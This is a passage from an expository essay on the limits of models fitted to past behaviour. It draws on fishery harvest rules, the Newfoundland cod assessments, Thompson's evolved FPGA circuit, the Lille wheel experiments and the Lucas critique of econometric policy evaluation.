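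The loss also came from updating beliefs about growth, not from counting fish. Even the manager who never learned set each year's catch from a new count. UC Santa Barbara's *The Value of Information* describes research, led by the ecologist Adrian Stier, that found monitoring extraordinarily valuable when a stock is near the threshold of collapse. Adjusting to new conditions can also help when a stock's productivity changes. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules for three such stocks and found that adaptive rules could keep more fish in the water in bad periods and allow larger catches in good ones.

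Experiments with living organisms support the related claim that a good fit to past data may not settle what an intervention will do. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) fitted models to 110 experimental communities of three to five species. For each community, many very different sets of parameters fitted equally well but left unclear how the species would respond to standard management actions. The data could not determine what kinds of interactions the species had. These models also forecast poorly, so they were not examples of the trap itself.

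### A decision rule learned by trial in a simulator

If the catch is what matters, a manager could skip the forecast and adjust the decision rule directly. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind many game-playing programs, does this. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its rule to increase that reward. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) used it to set catches in four simulated fisheries.

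Their rule was a small neural network, a flexible formula with a few thousand adjustable numbers. It took in the size of every population and gave the share of each fished species to catch that year. The reward was the total catch over 200 simulated years. If any species declined by more than roughly 90 to 95%, the run ended early with a penalty, which was larger the earlier the run ended. Training took an hour at most.

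They compared the learned rule with constant escapement and with constant mortality, which means catching the same fraction of the stock every year. They tuned these standard rules too, by trying many settings in the same simulations and keeping the best. The results over 100 test runs were as follows:

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species, close to a sudden collapse | The learned rule matched constant escapement, and constant mortality did considerably worse |
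| Three species, one of them fished | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The learned rule did best, and constant escapement did worst |
| The same, while the growth rate of one fished species halves over a century | The learned rule kept its lead |

In the three-species fisheries, a predator eats two competing species. Nobody catches the predator, but it may starve when boats take both of its prey. Under the standard rules, runs often ended early, mostly because the predator had nearly died out. Lowering the constant fraction prevented many of these near-extinctions but also noticeably reduced the reward.

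The learned rule resembled constant escapement, except that the number of fish it left depended on the population sizes of the other species. When the predator became scarce, the rule cut fishing on both prey species, which left the predator more food. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues saw this by plotting the rule's output against the three population sizes, although the network's individual numbers were hard to interpret.

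The plots for the single-species fishery also showed a flaw in the rule, which set heavy fishing at some very low stock sizes. The researchers think this is probably because the stock often came close to extinction early in training, and when the stock is about to be lost anyway, catching what is left earns more. Later the program got better at avoiding collapse, so it rarely returned to those stock sizes and never corrected the rule there. Because those sizes came up so rarely, the flaw hardly affected the rule's score. In a real fishery that had collapsed for some other reason, the rule could wipe out the remaining stock.

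They also tested whether the advantage depended on their choice of parameters. When they randomly changed all the parameters of the most complex fishery, by a typical amount of up to 20%, the learned rule still beat constant escapement on average. But they trained a new network and retuned constant escapement for each altered fishery. The test shows that the training method works in a range of fisheries, but not whether a rule trained in one would transfer to another.

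The program never inferred a population model, but it trained in a simulator whose equations determined how the fish would respond to every catch. In practice, scientists would have to estimate those equations from real data, and an error in them could carry over into the rule, much as an error in the operating models could carry over into the whale formula. The simulated managers also knew every population exactly and carried out every catch perfectly. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues thought that practical use would probably require training one rule on many different simulated ecosystems, which they left for later because it needs much more computing.

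Learning without a model can also make poor use of data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested several learning methods on a logistic fishery, giving each the same limited experience. Methods that fitted a model of the fish came close to the best possible result. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without fitting a model, did much worse. The stock was simple, which left little room for error in a fitted model.

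### Walleye and the value of one more measurement

A follow-up, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), simulated a more realistic fishery, for walleye in Alberta's lakes. Walleye there occasionally produce an enormous number of young, and the simulated managers saw only an imprecise survey of the stock. The paper compared neural networks with three simpler rules, including the one the Canadian government recommends, which reduces fishing when the stock is low.

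When the goal was the largest total catch, rules with very different shapes did almost equally well. Their average scores ranged from 229 to 253, and each rule's score typically varied by about 24 between runs. One rule fished in bursts, and another took 13% of the fish every year. A high score was therefore weak evidence of which pattern of fishing had produced it, and even weaker evidence about the biology of walleye. When the goal was a steady catch, the simple rules again did about as well as the networks, except for the government's rule, which did somewhat worse.

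The exception was trophy fishing, where only fish more than ten years old counted. A network that also received the average weight of the fish scored about 30% higher than any other rule. It waited until a large generation had grown up, then took as much as three-quarters of the fish in a short burst. A network without the weight did no better than taking a constant share, so the gain came from the extra measurement. The 30% may be slightly too high, because the search for the best settings of the government's rule probably stopped too soon. That rule is the same as taking a constant share when both of its stock thresholds are zero, yet its tuned version scored lower than the constant share in the trophy test.

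### The Newfoundland cod assessments

Unlike in these simulations, nobody knew how many fish there were off Newfoundland. On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, halted cod fishing off northeast Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Edmonds and ní Aodha use the collapse of the cod stock as a warning about models. For much of the 1980s, official assessments had shown the stock growing. In 1989 the fisheries department published revised figures indicating that it had overestimated the cod by up to a factor of two.

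These assessments were representational. Their main output was supposed to be the amount of cod in the sea, and that figure was wrong. Baird, Bishop and Murphy explained how this happened in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1990). They worked for the department, and Baird and Bishop had written the 1987 assessment.

The scientists reconstructed the stock from the ages of the cod that boats had caught. Such a reconstruction is least certain for the latest year, when most of the younger fish are still in the sea, so the scientists had to choose a current rate of fishing that agreed with two other sources of data, the catch rates of commercial boats and the department's own research surveys. The surveys always indicated a smaller stock. The scientists usually settled on a figure midway between the two, though they later acknowledged that they had no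 justification for any particular weighting. They also had three statistical criteria for choosing the rate, but these nearly always gave different values, and the scientists did not apply them the same way every year. The resulting stock size was therefore partly a product of tuning, though it looked like a measurement.

In 1986 the research survey found far more cod than in the two years before. Scientists had reasons to distrust the earlier counts. The water near the bottom had been unusually cold, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, even though few boats were catching them. So the scientists weighted the high count heavily, and in 1987 they estimated the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tons. Three years later they put the 1986 stock at only about 60% of the earlier estimate. The 1986 survey count had been far too high. Commercial catch rates had more than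 tripled between 1978 and 1985, but partly because the fleet had become more efficient.

### Competing explanations of the collapse

Edmonds and ní Aodha report that an official inquiry by the Northern Cod Review Panel found the department's estimates essentially useless as a basis for management. The panel described the scientists as overconfident and "lulled by false data signals", but conceded that it was judging in hindsight. The scientists had only short series of data for a vast area, and boats had misreported what they caught and threw away.

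Another explanation is the relationship between science and government. Edmonds and ní Aodha cite Finlayson's argument that scientists and officials were so committed to the idea that the stock was recovering that they interpreted their models as confirming it. Inshore fishermen had disputed the official figures for years. If Finlayson is right, better statistics alone might not have helped, because scientists and officials would still have chosen the interpretation they expected.

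The role of the commercial data is also in dispute. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) pointed out that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. It tested the one about commercial data by re-estimating the stock from the research surveys alone.

A bad assessment harms a stock only if people act on it, and researchers disagree about why the cod declined. On one account, fishing increased greatly after the mid-1980s and the stock shrank gradually without the surveys detecting it. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* supports a gradual decline, and estimates that unreported catches by inshore fishermen may have tripled by the late 1980s and early 1990s. But fishing does not easily explain why offshore surveys found cod still declining steeply after 1992, when the commercial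 fishery was already closed. Test fishing near the coast, meanwhile, produced catch rates above normal commercial levels. Few young cod had survived from the 1983 and 1984 generations, which would have reduced the stock even with an accurate assessment.

The revised estimate also did not bring the catch down to the level it implied. By early 1989 the scientists had calculated that the usual target rate of fishing would allow a catch of 125,000 tons that year, but the official limit was 235,000 tons.

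## A circuit and a wheel improved by trial without an explanation

Researchers can rerun a circuit on a laboratory bench and take it apart, which they can't do with a fishery. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex had a computer program improve a circuit by trial and error until it worked almost perfectly. He then tried to find out how it worked, but only partly succeeded.

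### A hundred cells and no clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small identical cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell combines signals from its neighbours by a simple logical rule, such as "on if both inputs are on", and can pass the result to any of its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits set the rules and connections of all 100 cells.

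The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each wave, but Thompson gave it no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Thompson wrote that many people thought the task could not be done.

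His program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. It began with 50 random strings. The program loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average voltages during the two tones, regardless of which was higher. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parent strings, which it was more likely to pick if they had scored high, and each new string carried two or three random changes on average.

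An earlier version of the score registered only whether the output counted as on or off. The search failed because a circuit that was slightly better than its parents scored no higher than they did. Thompson also had to correct a small measurement bias. Without the correction, circuits that merely connected the input to the output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit's output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", in Thompson's words, but they were getting closer to the target. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and he stopped the search after 5,000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

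This is adaptation in a very pure form. The score depended only on the output, and no theory of electronics guided the changes.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced the wiring backwards from the output. About half of the cells and wires had no path to it, so in theory they could not affect it. He then tested the cells with a second program, which picked a cell at random, clamped its output at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

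This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including a few that should not have mattered according to the wiring diagram. One of these carried signals for other cells, but the output of its own logic was not connected to anything. Holding that output at a fixed value still severely impaired the circuit's performance.

The diagram was a representational model of the chip, and it works well for ordinary designs. The cells are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, but engineers follow rules, usually involving a clock, that give each cell time to settle fully on or off before its inputs change. Under those rules, only the connections on the diagram matter. Thompson's search did not follow these rules, and he suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

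Clamping can miss cells whose individual effects are small. The program detected no change as it clamped some cells in one corner one by one, but the circuit was noticeably worse once they were all clamped. Thompson had to settle these cases himself by watching the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Anyone who disables parts one by one and looks for a drop in performance can make the same mistake.

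### How the circuit times a pulse

Thompson and his colleague Layzell later analyzed the circuit much further and found that its output changes only when the input drops from high to low. A single short pulse sends the output high and a single long one sends it low, although nobody had selected the circuit for responding to single pulses.

They then redrew the circuit as ordinary logic. While the input is high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit are broken, and the cells settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. Each high pulse lasts half a millisecond for a 1 kHz tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for a 10 kHz tone, and once the cells have settled, nothing in the circuit seems to change until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted.

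This was so hard to believe that they checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but when it kept working they saw no activity in any of the loops. A detector they built for very brief stray signals found none. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips ever told the tones apart.

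The most useful clue came from the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to the tones began to oscillate after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams.

From this, Thompson and Layzell could explain most of the final circuit. One part starts to oscillate slightly differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the rest turns that difference into a steady output. The result depends on tiny delays in the wires between the parts. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside those wires. When they varied the delays in a simulation of this stage, it had a similar effect to interfering with the unconnected cells, which suggests that those cells fine-tune the delays.

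They never found out what stores the length of the pulse while the circuit is still. They ruled out circulating signals and the chip's own heat. They guessed that it was a small electric charge slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon, but they couldn't confirm it.

The circuit's normal input and output could not have shown how it worked, just as the heater setting could not show whether the heater was weak or the house was leaky. Thompson and Layzell learned what they did by interfering with the circuit and giving it inputs it had never received. Their explanation was partial but still useful. Circuits with feedback can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, which a search based on five-second tests would never detect. Because every pulse returns this circuit to the same logical state, Thompson and Layzell could conclude that such a failure was very unlikely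 without running it for years.

### Moving the circuit

A circuit that relies on the physical details of one piece of silicon might not work on another. Thompson tested this by loading the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. If its output was always at one of the two proper voltages, that means it was wrong roughly 3.5% of the time. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

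These losses are modest for a design that depends on effects missing from the wiring diagram, but too large for a component that has to be right every time. They were also easy to repair. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance. But when Thompson moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit performed worse, though a different member performed perfectly. The extra tuning had fitted the best circuit to the new corner without making it work equally well in both.

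The temperature tests were more encouraging. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31 °C it gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so both training tones were well clear of these limits. Heating the chip raised the limits and cooling lowered them. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At either temperature, the output for one of the two tones began to flicker.

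The circuit had therefore become tolerant of the one condition that happened to vary while the program was tuning it. Thompson proposed to produce such tolerance deliberately by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it worked across all of them. The whale scientists did something similar with simulated stocks, but Thompson could use the real hardware, and because the chips could run at the same time, the search would be no slower. He expected that this could make a general solution easier to find than a specialized one, but he was not certain it would succeed, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

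The 1997 results support the plan only indirectly. They show that a circuit tuned at varying temperatures can tolerate that variation, but nobody ran the same search at a constant temperature for comparison. The method of combining the scores would also matter, because with a simple average, a circuit that was perfect on nine chips and useless on the tenth would still get 90% of the maximum score.

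### A wheel passed down a line of students

Thompson's program had no measurable understanding, but people who improve a tool by trial might gain some as they work. Researchers who study the history of technology disagree about how much understanding people need to make such improvements. Some think bows and kayaks came from generations of people copying what worked and keeping small improvements that they often did not understand. Others give more credit to people's ability to reason about how objects work.

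In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment conducted in Lille that measured performance and understanding separately. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible settings. A student chose a setting on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights, and the student saw the wheel's speed.

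Two things determine how fast the wheel rolls. It spins more easily if the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia, or resistance to being spun. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle or on the downhill side, which means moving the top weight or the downhill one outward. Moving a weight outward raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between a better start and a lower moment of inertia.

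The students worked one at a time in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. Payment depended partly on how well the next person did. Between the first and fifth students, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour. At those speeds, the wheel took about 29 seconds and just under 25 seconds respectively. The fastest possible wheel rolled at about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed around 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

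After their tries, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in their moment of inertia and five in their centre of mass. Although the wheels had improved a great deal along the chains, the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Test scores barely changed across the chain, although the last students did slightly better than those in chains without theories. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both principles, and 18 got one that covered neither.

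Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle got better at judging inertia and worse at judging the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. This is probably because students who believed the inertia theory mostly built balanced wheels, which can't show the effect of an unbalanced one. Some students without any theory also built only balanced wheels, and their test answers showed the same pattern. The manager in Boettiger's simulation who kept fishing the stock down to 5 had a similar problem.

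### Was the test fair?

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex says that the students had "no clue about why it works". His results support a weaker claim. The students did better on the test than random answers would have. Their settings were not random either, as they tended to put the centre of mass on the axle or above it on the downhill side. This suggests that they began with some useful intuitions.

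Derex and Boyd (2020), in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, made the more careful claim that improvement in a technology isn't necessarily tied to how well individuals understand it. They were replying to François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, who had argued that technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, drives the growth of technology. Derex and Boyd said they had never claimed that reasoning plays no role. They objected that nobody has time to work out everything alone. Even a lone learner who could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin would also need warm clothes, harpoons and everything else for life in the Arctic. Osiurak and Reynaud answered in *The elephant in the China shop* (2020) that their view did not minimize social learning. By then the two sides disagreed more about how much reasoning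 and copying each contribute than about whether both matter.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak also criticized the answer options in the Lille test. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those points whatever they understood. The scores are consistent with this, since the students averaged less than the 5 out of 10 expected from guessing between the two wheels.

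The complaint doesn't fully explain the result. Wasted answers would have lowered everyone's score, including the first students', so they could make a rise in understanding look smaller but would not by themselves hide it. The test's imprecision is at least as important. The interval estimate for the change in score from one student to the next ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of a whole point out of ten over the four steps of a chain would still fit the data.

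Osiurak's group rebuilt the apparatus in Lyon with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and without a "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, found that this time understanding rose along the chain as the wheels got faster. A later paper from the same side of the debate, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), suggested that this happens because people reconstruct a design rather than copy it blindly, and their reasoning leads them towards similar good solutions.

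The Lyon result is good evidence that people can learn how a system works while they improve it, but weaker evidence that the learning caused the improvement. A student who receives two fast wheels has better examples to learn from than one who receives two slow ones, so understanding could have improved because the wheels got faster.

### A third laboratory

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains of five. All participants passed on written theories. In a third of the chains, the experimenter also asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In another third, participants passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. The wheels got faster in all three groups, much as they had in Lille and Lyon.

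The researchers used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but removed the "no difference" option. Scores rose only slightly, and participants with faster wheels did not score higher. This suggests that option was not the main reason for the flat scores in Lille. But when the researchers graded the written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose over the first four generations, and participants with faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

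That is a fair criticism of the test, but the written theories are also an uncertain measure of understanding. Each participant had read the previous person's theory and could repeat it, so a good theory from the fourth person in a chain may show what that person understood or only what earlier participants had written. Grades and speeds also both rose along the chain, so they would tend to go together even if neither influenced the other.

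Högberg and colleagues doubted that any version of the experiment could reveal much about human evolution. Participants moved sliders on a screen and never handled the wheel, and some were surprised to learn that a real one was in front of them.

### Theories that outlast the evidence

In its next experiment, the Lille group dealt with the problem of inherited theories by choosing them in advance. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) divided 200 people into five groups of 40. Four groups each received a different theory from an earlier participant, and the fifth received none. Everyone then had five tries with the wheel and a final run that paid triple. Before seeing the result of the final run, they each wrote down their own theory.

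Not one of the 40 people who received no theory arrived at the correct one, which says to keep every weight near the axle except the top one, and to put that a little further out. The other groups often ended with the theory they had started with:

| Theory | Wrote it at the end after receiving it | Wrote it at the end after receiving no theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, covering both principles | 45% | 0% |
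| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading, covering neither | 30% | 0% |

The misleading theory said that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones. People kept believing it even though every try gave an accurate speed and they had money at stake. Nearly everyone tried something new each time, so the groups tried about as many settings as each other, but people with the misleading theory mostly tried wheels that fit it. The speeds they saw helped them find the faster of these wheels but did not show them that other kinds were faster still.

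The wheels got faster in every group, including the one with the misleading theory, though that group seemed to improve more slowly. In the final run, the group with the inertia theory did about as well as the group with the correct theory, despite having only half of the physics. A fast wheel was therefore poor evidence that its builder had the right explanation, at least with only five tries.

Derex and colleagues could show this because they already knew the physics of the wheel and could judge a theory right or wrong regardless of the speed it led to. Thompson and Layzell couldn't check an explanation this way, since part of their circuit's success came from an effect that no model of the chip included. But their circuit shows more clearly that improvement doesn't require understanding. Thompson's program made its changes at random, whereas the students had intuitions about rolling and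 balance, so we can't tell how much of their progress came from keeping what worked.

Thompson also tested what happens when conditions change after the tuning, which the experimenters in Lille and Gothenburg did not. They could have done this by making the track longer. The early push from an unbalanced wheel would then probably matter less, and low inertia more. A student who knew both principles could move the top weight inward before the first run, while one who had only inherited the fastest setting would have to return to trial and error.

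## Economic equations that stopped holding when policy changed

People change what they buy, make and charge when they expect a new economic policy. If a government chooses a policy using an equation that describes past behaviour, the policy may change that behaviour, and the equation may no longer hold. Similarly, a hospital's risk prediction can change the treatment a patient gets.

From the 1950s, economists built large models of national economies out of equations that each related a quantity such as consumption or wages to several others. They chose the coefficients, the numbers that multiply the inputs, to fit past data. They then compared policies by simulating each planned path of taxes or spending. One group of equations described the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Simulations with these equations implied that a government could keep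 unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do. Even if economists had estimated the coefficients exactly right for the past, those coefficients could change as soon as the policy did.

### Where the 0.5 came from

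A stripped-down version of his Phillips curve example shows how. Suppose output rises above its normal level when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above normal = inflation − expected inflation

Lucas's explanation was that a seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. If she attributes some of a general rise to demand for her product, she produces more. Inflation that everybody expected doesn't mislead her, so it doesn't affect how much she produces.

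Under the old policy, inflation averages zero, and half of each year's inflation carries over into the next year, plus or minus an unpredictable amount. People who have lived with this rightly expect half of last year's inflation. Putting that into the first equation gives:

output above normal = inflation − 0.5 × last year's inflation

An economist who had never thought about expectations could find this second equation by trial and error, and it would fit perfectly as long as the old policy lasted. If inflation is 4% two years in a row, the equation puts output 2 points above normal in the second year. This is correct because people expected 2% inflation and the other 2 points surprised them.

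Now the government decides to hold inflation at 4% permanently. The fitted equation predicts 4 − 2 = 2 points of extra output every year. Output may rise for a year or two if nobody expected the change. But people who keep expecting 2% are wrong by the same amount every year, so they come to expect 4%. Output then returns to normal, while inflation stays at 4%. If the government announces the policy in advance and people believe it, output never rises.

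In the fitted equation, the 1 in front of inflation came from the sellers' behaviour and the 0.5 came from the old policy. Someone who knows this can work out what the fitted equation would become under policies that nobody has tried:

| Policy | Expected inflation | Fitted equation for output above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Half of inflation carries over, average zero | 0.5 × last year's | inflation − 0.5 × last year's |
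| Four-fifths carries over, average zero | 0.8 × last year's | inflation − 0.8 × last year's |
| Inflation stays near 4%, with random misses | 4% | inflation − 4 |

Data from the old policy could not have shown where the 0.5 came from. Suppose instead that firms always cut production somewhat in the year after an inflationary one because their costs catch up, and that expectations play no part. The fitted equation and every forecast under the old policy would be the same, but the permanent gain of 2 points would be real.

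The 1 is not entirely safe either. In Lucas's model, how strongly sellers react depends on how often a price rise turns out to be general. The coefficient is

β × variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

where β measures how much more sellers produce when they believe their own product has become relatively dearer, and the second variance counts only unexpected movements. If β is 2 and the two variances are equal, the coefficient is 1. If a more erratic policy makes the variance of the general price level four times as large, the coefficient falls to 0.4, because sellers learn to discount most price rises. Lucas expected β itself to be reasonably stable, since it depends on things like how easily firms can store their products.

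### Forecasters who kept adjusting their equations

Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well a few quarters ahead, and he attributed this to how forecasters kept adjusting them. Forecasters ignored most data from before 1947 and often re-estimated their equations. If an equation's recent forecasts had been too high, they lowered its constant by the average error. Such adjustments made the forecasts that the Wharton model's operators issued better than those from its published equations.

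Tuning a model to its recent errors works as long as conditions change slowly. Lucas compared this practice to a statistical model by Cooley and Prescott in which every coefficient takes a small random step each period. Last quarter's coefficients are a good guide to next quarter's, but after enough steps a coefficient could take almost any value. A model can therefore have small errors in the short run and still give no usable estimate of a policy's effects over decades.

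Lucas also thought that much of the drift came from people adapting to changes around them, and so was not random. A forecaster can update an equation after people adapt, but a government that introduces a new policy causes them to adapt. They can also do so quickly. Lucas expected a tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary to immediately raise the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they would keep up their usual spending while it lasted.

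### The tax credit that was worth more than it looked

In one of Lucas's examples, the standard method underestimated a policy's effect, so his critique does not imply that policy never works. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' spending on equipment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But governments often use an investment tax credit to boost spending in a slump, so firms know the credit will end and have a reason to buy equipment before it does.

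Lucas calculated how much the effect of an investment tax credit depends on how long firms expect it to last, using a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation. If the credit is available one year and usually gone the next, introducing it raises investment about seven times as much as introducing a credit that firms believe to be permanent. If the credit is off for five years on average and then lasts for one, the ratio is about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller.

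He could calculate the credit's effect because he had specified a rule for it, including how often it came and went, and had assumed that firms knew the rule. He wanted economists to analyze policy the same way. He concluded that they can compare the effects of alternative rules that people understand, but cannot forecast the effects of a series of unannounced decisions. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond therefore "must take the latter into their confidence".

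Economists soon tried to repair existing models along these lines. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed a way to rerun them so that people's expectations matched the policy being simulated, and used it to simulate different rates of money growth in two models, one of them from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

### Friedman's billiard player

The fitted equation had passed what many economists considered the right test. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the geometry and "could make lightning calculations from the formulas", though nobody believes that he does. Friedman was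 confident in the hypothesis because he thought a player who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

Suppose someone re-covers the table with slower cloth overnight. Anyone using the formulas can enter the new friction and get the first shot right. A player who relies on habit will leave the first few balls short. The "as if" hypothesis predicted the player's shots on the old table very well, but whether it predicts his first shot on the new one depends on how he actually chooses his shots. Friedman thought economists need not establish that kind of thing.

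Friedman's view conflicts with Lucas's less than it may seem. Friedman wanted theories to give correct predictions about "the consequences of any change in circumstances", and a new policy is a change in circumstances, so the fitted equation fails by his standard too. But before the government acts, the equation with expectations and the equation with a fixed lag have made identical forecasts, all of them correct, and their forecasts about the new policy can't yet be checked. Choosing between them at that stage requires other evidence, and an obvious source is how people form expectations.

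Lucas also reasoned in Friedman's style. He made the "as if" assumption that people forecast as well as their information allows, and he denied crediting them with "unnatural powers" of understanding a new policy at once. But he would not accept a model's good forecasts under one policy as evidence about another policy.

### Looking for coefficients that stay put

Past policy changes provide some evidence of how equations behave when policy changes, and econometricians use this evidence to test for super exogeneity. An input to an equation is super exogenous if the equation can be estimated without modelling how the input came about, and if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that drives the input changes.

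In the inflation example, an economist would first look for a date when inflation began to behave differently, say because four-fifths of it started to carry over each year instead of half. She would then estimate the output equation separately before and after that date. If the 0.5 came from expectations, it should become 0.8. If it came from a fixed lag in production, it should stay at 0.5, and inflation would pass the test for that change. The test requires a change in how inflation behaves, because no amount of data from the old policy could separate the two explanations.

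Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found that virtually none offered empirical support for the critique. They also tested the critique on British money demand, the relation between how much money people hold and things like prices, income and interest rates, and found evidence against it. They reported that numerous other studies had found evidence against it for other relations.

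Lucas's argument does not imply that every coefficient changes when policy does. If people decide how much money to hold without looking far ahead, the money-demand equation may well survive a new policy. But economists had cited the critique so often over two decades that one would have expected more demonstrated cases of it.

### Breaks that the tests miss

One explanation for the missing evidence is that the tests are poor at detecting what Lucas described. Glenn Rudebusch of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined this in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (working paper 2002, journal version 2005), using simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction. He started from two findings that seemed incompatible. The Federal Reserve had clearly changed how it set interest rates around 1980, yet simple equations that predicted output and inflation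 from their own past values and from interest rates often appeared stable throughout.

In his simulations, households and firms looked ahead, and the central bank switched from one decision rule to another halfway through. He took the rules from published estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after the change. Everyone in the simulated economy understood the new rule immediately. He generated 30 years of quarterly data under each rule, fitted the simple equations to both halves, and applied a standard test for a change in coefficients. He repeated this procedure 5,000 times for each combination of rules and model.

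The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Across 18 combinations in which the coefficients had changed, it typically detected the change about 6% of the time, and never more than 15.8%. When Rudebusch made the economy more than twice as sensitive to interest rates, the best detection rate was only 45%.

He concluded that the critique had mattered little in practice, because the coefficients had moved so little. In simulations, a shock to inflation or interest rates had much the same effects whichever rule had produced the data. This is reassuring for forecasts of the next few years but less so for permanent changes, as his average coefficients show. In the case with the 15.8% detection rate, the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. Holding output one point above normal would eventually raise inflation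 by 2.6 points according to the first equation, but by only 0.7 points according to the second.

Rudebusch also left out changes in the average inflation rate a central bank aims for, which matter most in the 4% example. Such a change shifts the constant in a fitted equation, as in the last row of the table above. He called this shift an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. He also warned that equations that had survived past policy changes would not necessarily suit a policy outside historical experience.

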